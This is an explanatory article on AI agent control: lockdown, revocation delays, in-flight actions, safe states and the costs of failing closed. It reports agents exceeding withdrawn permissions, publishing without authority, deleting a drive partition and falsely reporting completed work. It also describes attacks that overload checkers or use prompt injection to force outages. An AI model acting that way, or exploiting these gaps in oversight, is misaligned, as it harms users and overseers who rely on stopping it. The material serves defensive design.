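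Cutting off the network would stop the script that copies customer records if its connection goes through the part of the network CrowdStrike controls. Terminating the agent might not stop the script, because a program can keep running after the program that started it has ended. The product also can't be expected to find an agent on a machine that the company's security software doesn't cover, such as a developer's personal laptop, which is the same problem as OpenAI's unregistered engines.

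CrowdStrike lists blocking restarts as a separate function, which makes sense because companies often set up software to restart automatically after a crash, and the restarting program may not distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash. A stop order tied to a job ID can fail in the same way. If a terminated job restarts and registers under a new ID, the order doesn't cover that ID, so the engines can accept the job. A designer can prevent this by blocking the job's code and safety case as well as its ID until a person releases them. The accounts of Control Room don't describe how it handles restarts.

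Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing when to stop it. Security teams first have to detect the harmful behaviour and identify the agent responsible, before the damage is done. This is a fair objection to relying on a kill switch alone, especially for a company that doesn't know which of its 200 agents is using a stolen credential. But that company can stop all 200 at once and investigate afterwards, though it would lose some work. In OpenAI's September incident, detection worked and the staff knew which run was responsible, but they had no dependable way to stop the run in response to the alert.

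For the coding agents, a dependable stop needs to act in several places, each with its own delay. Suppose the company's gateway stops model requests within 35 seconds, its security software kills the agents' programs within two minutes, and its deployment keys remain valid for an hour. The models can't request new actions after 35 seconds, but a script already running on a company machine can continue for up to two minutes. If that script has copied a deployment key to a machine outside the company, someone there can keep deploying until the key expires, up to an hour later. The company's revocation delay is therefore one hour, which it can reduce by issuing keys that expire sooner or by having the deployment server check every key against a central list.

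## What happens to actions already under way when lockdown begins?

By the time a stop order has reached all 200 coding agents, some of them will be partway through an action. One agent has just asked to deploy. Another has a deployment in a queue, already approved by an engineer. A third has sent its deployment to the server and received no reply. Lockdown bars only new actions, so the company has to decide which of these deployments count as new and what to do about the rest.

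### The stages of an action

| Stage | The coding agent's deployment | What lockdown can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has requested it, but it hasn't passed the gate | Refuse it |
| Approved but not dispatched | An engineer has approved it, and it is waiting in the harness's queue | Cancel the approval and hold the request |
| Dispatched but unconfirmed | The deployment server may have received it but hasn't replied | Ask the server to stop it, and find out what happened |
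| Completed | Customers are using the new version | Nothing, though someone may be able to compensate for it |

The two middle rows cover the in-flight actions. The harness can stop an action by itself until the action is dispatched. After that, the company depends on what the tool can do.

Clearing the queue when lockdown begins isn't enough, because running agents keep producing requests. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for containing faults in groups of agents that pass data to one another. When a late alarm went off, the agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that the system could still prevent. The other 75 would come from work that hadn't run yet, so a gate has to keep blocking requests until lockdown ends.

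Many harnesses rely on the stop controls of an agent framework, a software library for building agents, but these controls don't always stop every action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks with small programs that recorded when each action took effect. Some actions took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. Five of the frameworks can require approval before an action. In all five, if an agent requested two actions at once and only one needed approval, the framework paused that one and carried out the other, so rejecting the plan could stop only the paused action. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. It didn't happen on more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time, but an attacker could cause it through prompt injection.

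Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that blocks any action from a cancelled run. It prevented every failure in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't block actions that don't pass through it.

Once a tool has received a request, cancelling it may have no effect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent cancel a request, but Zhan and colleagues point out that the receiver may ignore the cancellation and "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

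### What outlives the agent

Other work that an agent starts can also continue without it, as the script that copies customer records does. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent queues a job for a worker program on another system. The controller then successfully cancels the agent's task, revokes its access token and detects that the agent's process has exited, but the worker still carries out the job.

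| What remains | Why it survives | What lockdown has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Child agents | They run as separate processes, perhaps on other machines | Lock them down too, along with any agents they have started |
| Scheduled jobs | The scheduler starts them without asking the agent | Disable the schedule as well as any job already running |
| Issued credentials | Anyone with a copy can use them until they expire | Revoke them, or make the tools refuse them |

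The company can stop actions already under way only if it has a record of what each agent started. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes such a record for test environments, stored where the agents can't change it. A shutdown controller uses the record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The order can matter. For example, a program may be set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so the controller must disable that task before stopping the agent. If the record is incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work as well.

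A separate program should then check for running processes, pending tasks and access that still works. Zhu and Wang give this check three possible results: the agent's authority has ended everywhere, it is still in use somewhere, or its status is unknown. Counting an unknown status as success would make the system fail open.

Agents that are not the locked agent's children may also have read its output. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, a planning agent gave a smart-home assistant a faulty schedule. Blocking the schedule after the assistant had read it did not reduce the number of wrong lamp commands that got through, which stayed at 13 per run. Airlock keeps a record of which agent read what, and it blocked all of these commands while an unrelated automation agent kept working. A company without such a record may have to lock down every agent that could have read the bad data.

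### Refuse, cancel, let finish or compensate

Refusing is right for almost anything the harness hasn't dispatched, because nothing has happened yet. The exception is a queued action that completes an earlier one. Suppose the coding agent has taken the customer website offline for maintenance, and its request to bring the site back is still in the queue. If lockdown refuses that request, the site stays down until a person restores it. Engineers can register such pairs beforehand as a single action, or give the on-call staff a way to do the second half. (Machines that are dangerous to halt need rules of their own.)

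For an action already dispatched, the choice depends on whether someone can undo its effects and how much harm it does to stop halfway:

| | Stopping halfway does little harm | Stopping halfway does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Effects can be undone | Cancel, for example when copying files to a test server | Let it finish and reverse it later if necessary, for example when converting a database that has a backup |
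| Effects can't be undone | Cancel at once, for example when 3,000 of 10,000 emails to customers have gone out | Let it finish unless the finished result would be worse, for example when installing software on devices that may not restart if interrupted |

The reason for the lockdown can override this table. If a thief used a stolen credential to start the database conversion, finishing it may be what the thief wants. "Let finish" should therefore apply only to actions that aren't under suspicion, and only up to a time limit. Engineers should decide in advance which actions qualify, because an agent under an attacker's influence could claim that anything is unsafe to interrupt.

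Compensation at least partly repairs the unwanted effects of a completed action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes it in rollback, which returns an agent to an earlier saved state and runs compensating actions for what it has done since. An agent in lockdown can't be allowed to take compensating actions on its own, because a refund or a correction email is a new action with outside effects. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, treat compensation as a separate operation that needs its own permission and can fail or time out.

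Some damage can't be undone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, describes how Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a booking system and couldn't restore the person's place.

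### When an approval is older than the facts

Even without a lockdown, the facts behind the queued deployment may have changed since the engineer approved it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evaluation–execution gap. In the paper's example, an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the payment now needs senior review.

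Their design separates the approval, which records a decision, from an allowance, which permits the action to run:

1. When someone approves an action, a controller stores the facts behind the decision, such as the amount, the evidence, the version of the policy and the approver's authority.
2. The controller issues an allowance that lasts only while those facts stay the same.
3. New events go into a log. If one of them changes a stored fact, the controller cancels the allowance and decides again. Unrelated events have no effect.
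4. Immediately before dispatch, the program that holds the payment credentials asks the controller whether the allowance is still current. No event may enter the log between this check and the dispatch.

In the example, the new estimate cancels the allowance, and the payment waits for review. The allowance stays cancelled even if the estimate later returns to $4,800. Likewise, if the company makes the operating mode one of the stored facts, a lockdown cancels every allowance, and lifting the lockdown doesn't revive any of them.

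Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 hand-written cases, with no live agent and no real payments. They compared their controller with a simpler one that decides once and never rechecks. Fifteen approvals became invalid after they were given. The new controller held 14 of these actions before dispatch. The other had already been dispatched when the facts changed, so it needed compensation. The simpler controller, by design, could catch none of the 15. The new controller also sent more actions to a person, 14 out of 43 compared with 5. In one harmless case, it required a second approval although the changed amount was still within the same limit.

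Another comparison tested a rule that makes the controller cancel an approval after any change to the case. In five cases full of irrelevant events, this rule caused 74 new decisions and five needless cancellations, while the selective rule, which cancels only when a stored fact changes, caused none. But the selective rule is safe only if the list of stored facts is complete, since a missing fact can leave an invalid approval in force.

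The researchers acknowledge several limits. They wrote both the rules and the test cases, and they chose a baseline that was bound to lose. An ordinary policy check at dispatch could catch many of the same changes. They didn't measure speed or the burden on reviewers in a live system. The controller also can't stop an action that bypasses it, respond to information that hasn't reached its log, or prevent the facts from changing after dispatch.

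There is better evidence that the gap exists in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. One of those five cases is very close to a lockdown failure, because OpenClaw carried out a queued action after its policy had become stricter.

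Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would detect a change without being told. Each agent had instructions to act only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and the test withdrew the approval or changed a condition partway through the task. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B still did so in 15, mostly because it had sent the change before the notice could arrive. Telling agents about a lockdown is therefore worthwhile, but the tool still has to refuse unauthorised changes.

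In another test, coding agents fixed a bug and published the result after losing permission to publish. When the publishing service checked only that its own files hadn't changed, the three strongest models published in all 12 runs. When it also checked the permission at the moment of publishing, none of them did. Measures that keep the check separate from the action seem much less effective. *Mind the Gap* (2025), the first study devoted to this kind of flaw in language-model agents, combined rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tool calls. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this reduced the share of flawed runs only from 12% to 8%.

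### A mode number that the tool checks

A request can leave the harness just before lockdown begins and reach the tool just after. The company can catch such requests by numbering its mode changes. The control service adds one to a counter at every change, and each approved request carries the counter's value from when it was approved. The tool refuses any request with an older value. If the coding agent's request is approved at 41 and lockdown raises the counter to 42, the deployment server refuses the request no matter how long the network delays it.

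*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls a number like this an authority epoch. It warns that a current number shows that the agent's authority hasn't changed, but doesn't prove that a particular approval is still valid. The test report behind the deployment may be out of date, so the tool needs to check both the number and the report.

The tool also needs the latest number. In simulated tests by Zhu and Wang, a scheduled action still took effect when they only cancelled the task, or when they raised the number centrally without sending it to the tool. When the tool also had the new number, it refused the action, even after a restart. The revocation delay therefore includes the time it takes to update the slowest tool. Airlock's gateway uses the same lock for stop orders and the final check, so that a stop order can't arrive between the check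 and the action.

If a harness can save and restore its state, the mode number has to be stored outside that state, or a rollback could bring back the number from before the lockdown. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found a similar problem with approvals in five agent runtimes, where one approval could run an action twice if someone returned the run to an earlier state. The approvals had no expiry time and no single-use number of their own.

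### Credentials that expire

A tool that can't check a mode number may still check whether a credential has expired. If keys last five minutes and the control service stops renewing them at lockdown, every key will expire within five minutes, even if the service can't reach the machines that hold them. The trade-off is similar to the one for Control Room's cache. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), frequent renewal or an online check makes revocation possible but slows each transaction.

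If a tool checks authority only when it accepts a request, a key that expires afterwards doesn't stop that request. Zhu and colleagues distinguish such tools from those that check authority when the effect takes place. A key can also expire between two steps of an action and leave the action half done, so a key's lifetime should be longer than the longest action that has to finish.

Sometimes the approval service and the tool belong to different organisations and can't check everything at the same instant. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The permit can stay valid during a lockdown until it expires, so its lifetime also counts towards the revocation delay.

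### Request keys

When a dispatched action gets no reply, it may or may not have taken effect. Checking for the effect may not settle the question, because it will be absent both if the request never arrived and if the request is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that even repeated checks cannot settle it unless the tool has a known maximum processing time.

Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and deployment. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked first, and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs. In 90% of the runs with a repeated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so people sorting out what happened can't rely on its report.

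A request key is a unique label that the harness attaches to an action before sending it. The tool stores the key and, if the same request arrives again, returns the original result instead of repeating the action. When Li let every action carry a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left out the key or changed it. This can easily happen after a restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that an agent tends to write a slightly different request the second time. The harness should therefore create and store the keys. *RetryBench* (2026) adds that protection against duplicates depends on how long the tool stores a key and on the details of the request staying the same.

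During lockdown, people should use an action's idempotency key to look up the action, not to resend it. Resending is safe if the first request took effect, because the tool just returns the result. But if the first request never arrived, resending it during lockdown carries out the action for the first time.

### How long the damage can continue

The longest time an agent can go on causing effects after something goes wrong is

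$$T_{\text{exposure}} \le T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{revoke}} + T_{\text{action}}$$

Here $T_{\text{revoke}}$ is the revocation delay (35 seconds for OpenAI's Control Room) and $T_{\text{action}}$ is the duration of the longest action that nobody can interrupt. In the worst case, the slowest tool accepts one more action just before the order reaches it, and that action runs for its full length. If the agent starts $r$ actions per minute, it can start at most $r\,(T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{revoke}})$ actions. $T_{\text{action}}$ doesn't add new actions, but it delays when people can be sure everything has stopped.

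Suppose a payments agent charges 40 customers' cards for their monthly invoices, one every 30 seconds. Just before it starts, someone loads a price list that contains errors. A monitor detects the errors five minutes into the run. An engineer takes two minutes to order a lockdown, and the order takes up to 30 seconds to reach the payment gateway. The payment provider can take up to ten minutes to process a charge.

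| Design | Longest exposure | Charges the agent can start |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 17.5 minutes | 15 |
| Detection takes one minute | 13.5 minutes | 7 |
| No revocation delay | 17 minutes | 14 |
| Provider needs at most one minute | 8.5 minutes | 15 |

In this example, faster detection saves eight customers from a possibly wrong charge, while a perfect stop mechanism saves one.

The bound is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it, and delays that are small in a quiet test can grow under load. In Zhan and colleagues' pilot runs, 99% of control messages took effect within about a third of a second. In the main tests, that figure rose to 2.3 seconds at the busiest site. With 63 agents running at once, the records that Airlock relies on arrived tens of seconds late, and harmful actions got through after the alarm in 21 of 22 runs. The bound also assumes that the company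 knows about everything the agent started, including scheduled jobs that could still run a week later if nobody disables them.

### Forty payments

When the payments agent's lockdown takes effect, 12 charges have settled, 3 are unconfirmed and 25 are in the queue with their approvals.

The 25 queued charges are the easiest to handle. Lockdown raises the mode number, so the payment gateway would refuse them even if a faulty harness sent them. The harness holds the charges rather than deleting them, because the finance team needs to know which customers it still has to charge. Their approvals were based on the faulty price list, so each charge needs a corrected amount and a new approval, even after lockdown ends. If a charge can't wait, someone in finance can charge the customer by hand and remove the entry from the queue so that nobody charges the same invoice twice.

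For the three unconfirmed charges, a person or a separate read-only program looks up each request key with the provider. Suppose the results are as follows:

- The provider has settled the first charge, and only its reply was lost.
- The second is still being processed. The provider doesn't offer cancellation, so the company has to let it finish, and it settles four minutes later.
- The provider has no record of the third. That isn't yet proof, because the request could still be on its way. After the provider's ten-minute maximum, a second lookup also finds nothing, so finance treats the charge as never made and adds it to the held group.

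Now 14 charges are settled and 26 are held. If the provider had no maximum processing time, the third charge would have to stay on the unconfirmed list, and finance shouldn't charge that customer again until the provider confirmed in writing that the first request would never go through.

Lockdown can't change the 14 settled charges. Finance compares them with the correct price list and finds that five customers paid too much. The agent has the details needed to refund them, but it has to stay locked because its judgement or data may be what went wrong. The engineer who ordered the lockdown shouldn't issue the refunds either, since the authority to stop an agent doesn't include authority over the company's money. Someone in finance who is already authorized to issue refunds should do it from their own account. For a larger batch, finance could approve a list and give it to a simple program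 that can only return the listed amounts to the original cards.

Each refund needs the same checks as any other action. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) uses the example of a refund for a defective product and lists conditions that must still hold when the refund is issued, including that nobody has already refunded the order, that the amount is within the limit and that whoever issues it has the authority. The first condition matters here because a customer may already have complained and been refunded by another member of staff. Each refund also needs its own request key, since the reply to a refund can get lost too. Even a correct refund may not be enough, because the company may also owe the customer the bank's fee if the overcharge put their account into overdraft.

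## When is stopping not the safe state, and what does failing closed cost?

The company with the payments agent could stop it at any moment, because a charge that goes out a few hours late does little harm. Other agents control things that keep moving or still need attention after the agent stops. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. A robot arm that loses power while holding an engine block may drop it. If an agent that adjusts the cooling in a data centre goes into lockdown, the fans stay at their last setting, and the servers may overheat when they get busier.

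Similar problems arise in ordinary office software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the data company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, and that shutting them all down because of one agent could do more damage than the agent would.

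Refusing an action is safe only if the world can do without that action for a while. A designer can therefore go through the agent's jobs and work out what happens if nobody does them:

| Agent's job | If nobody does it for an hour | Reasonable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy new software | Customers keep using the old version | Lockdown |
| Control data-centre cooling | Servers may overheat | A thermostat takes over |
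| Fly a delivery drone | The drone crashes | Fly to the nearest landing site |
| Pick out urgent messages to a clinic | Urgent messages wait unread | Forward every message to the staff |

In the last three rows, the agent can still go into lockdown. Something simpler does its job in the meantime, so the service keeps running.

### Safe states that take work

A spacecraft can't make itself safe by switching off, because it would lose power and get too cold. Its safe mode usually turns off the science instruments, points the solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. This is an active safe state, meaning the system has to keep working to reach or maintain it.

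On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe flew past Pluto, its main computer overloaded. The probe switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and contacted Earth. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, so it had to do this without help. Science work resumed on 7 July. A pause of several hours during the flyby would have lost observations that nobody could repeat, so for that period the engineers had set the probe to handle a fault and rejoin its schedule rather than stop and wait for instructions.

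The SAE J3016 standard for automated vehicles defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that a person or the automated system brings the vehicle to when the trip can't or shouldn't continue, to reduce the risk of a crash. The vehicle might brake in its lane or leave traffic first. At Level 3 of the standard's six levels of automation, the system can ask a person in the vehicle to take over, but at Levels 4 and 5 it must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without one. An agent whose only fallback is to ask an engineer is like a Level 3 car, and it has no fallback if the engineer is asleep.

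An active safe state can also be the wrong one. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Staying still would have been safer. The misclassification led to the wrong fallback, which is a good reason to make a fallback depend on as few sensors and as little software as possible.

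### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for control systems whose best software is too complicated to verify. Simplex has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, and a decision module that switches between them. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used the Boeing 747's older control laws.

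The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while the system is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which that controller can keep it safe. A drone three kilometres from the nearest landing site with 10% of its battery left may be flying normally, but if it needs 20% to get there, no controller can land it safely.

Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, and $N(x)$ the set of states the system could be in at the next check if the complex controller stays in charge from state $x$. The complex controller may continue only if

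$$N(x) \subseteq R$$

Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately. If the system starts in $R$, this rule keeps it recoverable. Either every possible next state is in $R$, or the simple controller takes over from the current state, which is in $R$ because the previous check ensured it. The complex controller can crash or misbehave in any way between checks, since $N(x)$ already allows for that. But the argument fails if $N(x)$ leaves out a possibility or the simple controller doesn't work.

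For the drone, suppose flying uses 4% of the battery per minute and the landing site is $t$ minutes away. The module checks every $T$ minutes. At worst, the complex controller flies directly away from the site until the next check, which uses $4T$ percent and adds $T$ minutes to the return. Ignoring wind, the complex controller may continue only if the remaining charge $E$, in percent, satisfies

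$$E - 4T \ge 4(t + T), \quad \text{or} \quad E \ge 4(t + 2T)$$

With the site five minutes away, the return itself takes 20% of the battery:

| Time between checks | Charge below which the simple controller must take over |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 21.3% |
| 1 minute | 28% |
| 5 minutes | 60% |

Slow checks can be safe if the module switches earlier, but the drone then does less useful flying. For an AI agent, $T$ also has to include the revocation delay. If a thermostat takes over the cooling 35 seconds after the stop order, the order has to come 35 seconds earlier than it would with an immediate takeover to keep the servers from overheating.

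Shortening the interval between checks does not protect against a call such as deleting a database that has no backup, because however short the interval is, $N(x)$ contains a state that no simple controller can repair. Such a call needs a gate that can block it before dispatch.

Simplex is harder to apply to office software than to a drone. Engineers can calculate how far a battery will take a drone, but nobody has comparable equations for what a coding agent might do to a company's systems in the next minute. Engineers can still list the agent's irreversible actions and gate them.

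### A supervised robot

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) credit Simplex with the idea of a well-verified controller that can override a less verified one. They apply a similar separation to robots that an AI agent directs. The agent can only request a skill, such as grasping an object, and a separate runtime layer decides whether and how the robot carries it out. Besides allowing, denying or escalating a request, the layer can modify it. Near people, for example, it lets the robot grasp the object but with less force and speed.

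While the skill runs, a monitor compares signals such as force, speed and progress with the current limits. If something goes wrong, the layer can pause or stop the robot, return it to an earlier safe state, or hand over to a person. A recovery manager can also retry a limited number of times, run a special recovery routine or switch to a lower-risk mode. In the paper's example, a robot fetching an object pauses when someone comes close and resumes once they leave. If its grip becomes unstable, it moves to a safe position instead of freezing.

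Each skill's description includes how to reverse it. The paper's sample entry for grasping is "release_and_retract". That suits a cup standing on a table, but an arm holding a heavy part above someone's feet mustn't let go. A single entry per skill isn't enough, because the right way to reverse a skill depends on where the robot is.

Qin and colleagues tested the design on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base, using six skills and four sets of rules, from a relaxed simulation to a space shared with people. They ran 1,000 randomised trials for each combination of method and task. Half the trials contained a forbidden request, and in the other half one of six problems arose during execution, such as too much force or a person coming too close. A separate experiment introduced failures such as a missed grasp or a blocked path and measured recovery. Two of the methods imitated AutoRT and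 RoboGuard, existing systems that check a robot's plans before it acts.

| Method | Forbidden requests blocked | Violations detected during execution | Violations that continued | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
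| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full runtime layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The filters blocked as many forbidden requests as the full layer but did not help once the robot had started moving. The recovery manager accounts for most of the successful recoveries in the last column. Removing it in a further test cut successful recoveries from 93.0% to 31.1%.

The 61.3% detection rate mostly reflects the researchers' own settings. They chose the probability that the simulated monitor would detect each violation under each set of rules, and those probabilities average 60%. Raising the probability to its maximum increased detection to 96.4% and left no violations continuing. The paper explains that a more sensitive monitor would raise more false alarms, but it doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the different sensitivities, so an engineer can't use these results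 to choose a setting.

The recovery rate stayed at about 90% even with the monitor's sensitivity set to zero, so it doesn't account for the problems that a real monitor would miss. Returning to an earlier state worked in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some skills have nothing to reverse. The monitor detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close, because it checked for them only under the rules for shared spaces. The layer refused no legitimate requests in the simulation, where permitted and forbidden requests were clearly separated, but Qin and colleagues expect false refusals on real robots.

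If the runtime layer crashes, the design halts everything, which the researchers acknowledge may cause failures when timing is critical. A simple controller that doesn't depend on the layer, as in Simplex, would handle that case better. For reflexes that have to work in under a millisecond, the researchers recommend putting the protection in the motor controller or the hardware.

### When refusing costs more than it saves

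Failing closed has a price even when stopping is physically safe. Suppose a checker is down and a request arrives. Let $p$ be the probability that the request is harmful, $H$ the damage if it is, and $C$ the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is the cheaper policy if

$$pH > (1-p)C$$

With invented figures for the coding agent:

| Request | $p$ | $H$ | $C$ | Expected damage if allowed | Expected cost of refusing |
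|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | 1 in 10,000 | €500 | €1 | €0.05 | €1.00 |
| Deploy to customers | 1 in 1,000 | €1,000,000 | €200 | €1,000 | €199.80 |

Given these numbers, the harness should let reads continue and refuse deployments. This is the usual way to limit lost work, and it lets an agent keep investigating a bug while it waits for permission to fix it.

But $p$ can rise while the checker is down, because an attacker who can break it will send harmful requests then. If that raises the share of harmful reads to one in ten, the expected damage becomes €50 against a cost of €0.90, and the harness should refuse reads as well. A sensible compromise is to list in advance the data that would do little harm even if an attacker read it, and allow only those reads. The list might include most source code, but it shouldn't include passwords or customer records.

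Stopping an agent will interrupt some work. ETN, a Finnish technology news site, reports a warning from the security company Check Point that shutting down an agent can leave a software migration, a customer's request or a report unfinished. Saving the agent's progress regularly reduces this loss, as does limiting what is stopped. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the manual stop button as a last resort because it typically stops everything. The TechRadar piece recommends being able to revoke one agent's keys, or its access to one database, without affecting the rest of the business.

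That requires preparation. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should list all their agents, divide them into smaller groups and give each workload its own identity. If the company with 200 coding agents had split them into 20 groups of ten, each with its own credential, and could trace a stolen key to one group, it would have to stop only ten agents, instead of all 200 as it would with a shared credential.

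### Forcing a shutdown

A fail-closed gate lets an attacker stop the agent without taking control of it, simply by overloading the policy service. If the checker is a language model, an unusually long or awkward input may make it time out. An attacker can also exploit the limits on repeated denials. Text that persuades Codex to request three forbidden actions in a row can end its turn, even though the reviewer correctly denied each one.

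The attacker may only want to interrupt the business, in which case failing closed turns a possible data theft into an outage. That is usually the better outcome, but not for a hospital's message service or a power plant. The attacker may also cause outages to get past the gate later, because after repeated stoppages a tired engineer may switch it to fail open, giving the attacker a way through that a direct attack couldn't provide.

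An input that crashes one checker can also crash identical spares, so a second checker with different software is better protection. When one agent's request crashes a checker, the harness can limit how far the failure spreads by restricting that agent and restarting the checker for the others. Engineers should treat repeated crashes as a possible attack. Switching a gate to fail open should require the same authority as loosening a mode.

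An active fallback takes away much of the attacker's reward. If an attacker breaks the cooling agent's checker and a thermostat takes over the fans, the data centre stays up and only uses a little more electricity. The thermostat must not depend on the checker, or the same attack would disable both.

### Users who switch the control off

According to ETN, Check Point also warns that users may try to get around security controls that interrupt their work too readily. The programmer in the earlier example did this by letting tool calls proceed after two seconds without a reply. False refusals are therefore a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because they may lead people to switch the control off.

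Better checkers interrupt agents less often. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge each tool call before it runs, using pairs of safe and unsafe actions in the same context to discourage excessive refusals. On two test sets, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77.3% compared with no guard, while the agents' average score for useful work fell by 2.8 points. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that guardrails on an agent's tool calls caused no measurable loss of completed tasks. In a different experiment, where a server corrected a model's written output, usefulness fell by 22.3%. Controls that check actions may therefore be more acceptable to users than controls that rewrite text, although the two experiments tested different tasks.

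### Steering an agent to a safe alternative

If a gate only refuses an action, the agent is left to find another way, which may be worse. Steering adds a safe alternative or an explanation to the refusal. For example, if the coding agent asks to deploy an untested version to customers, the gate can refuse and suggest deploying it to a test server first.

Check Point tested this approach in a research environment. According to ETN, the system compares each planned action with the agent's original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer a safe way to continue. Offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no security controls. ETN gives no figures and doesn't name the models or the attacks, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Check Point also has a commercial interest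 in the result because it sells runtime controls for agents, as Help Net Security's *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane* (2026) reports.

*Environment Steering*, a paper by university researchers (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar result. Its system tracks how data moves through an agent's tools and checks it against written policies. When an action breaks a policy, the system gives the agent feedback specific to that policy and situation. On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed more tasks than they did without any defence.

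In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of feedback from the effect of blocking a call. They wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tested five versions of the Qwen model on simulated customer-service tasks. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. Four of the five models completed more tasks when the guard named the broken rule and gave a hint than when it only refused. The system can also search for a similar call that keeps the user's intent, and prove that the policy permits it, without querying the model.

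Safety feedback might steer an agent from one dangerous action to another. *RAIL Guard* found no case of this in 31 attempts to revise a plan after such feedback, but with so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. The gate therefore needs to check the new action too. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), an agent that receives feedback must either give up or propose a new action for another check. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) also limits the number of attempts. Once they run out, the guard blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

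Check Point recommends steering only in some cases. If an outsider has taken control of an agent, the company wants an immediate, automatic stop, because a person can't react fast enough. It thinks a much more common problem is an agent that pursues its task too single-mindedly and uses a forbidden tool or deletes files when it meets an obstacle. Steering suits that agent because it still has a legitimate goal, whereas a hijacked agent would only learn from the feedback which actions the rules block.

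Steering also depends on a working checker. If the policy service is down, the harness can't check whether deploying to the test server is allowed either, so it has to refuse both requests. It can then offer only alternatives that engineers approved in advance and stored on the same machine.

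## How does an agent get out of lockdown?

An agent can try something else after one refused request, but in lockdown it has to wait until the lockdown ends. A held lockdown lasts until a person releases it, while a self-resetting lockdown ends when its trigger clears, for example when an alarm stops. Emergency stop buttons on factory machines are held. The button stays down after someone hits it, and even after it is pulled out again, an operator has to press the start button to restart the machine.

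### When a lockdown resets itself

Suppose the company locks down its coding agents whenever at least 5% of requests to its website fail, since a bad deployment may be the cause. One morning the failure rate hovers around that limit. The table compares two rules for automatic release:

| Time | Failed requests | Release below 5% | Release after three readings in a row below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
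| 10:00 | 5.4% | lockdown | lockdown |
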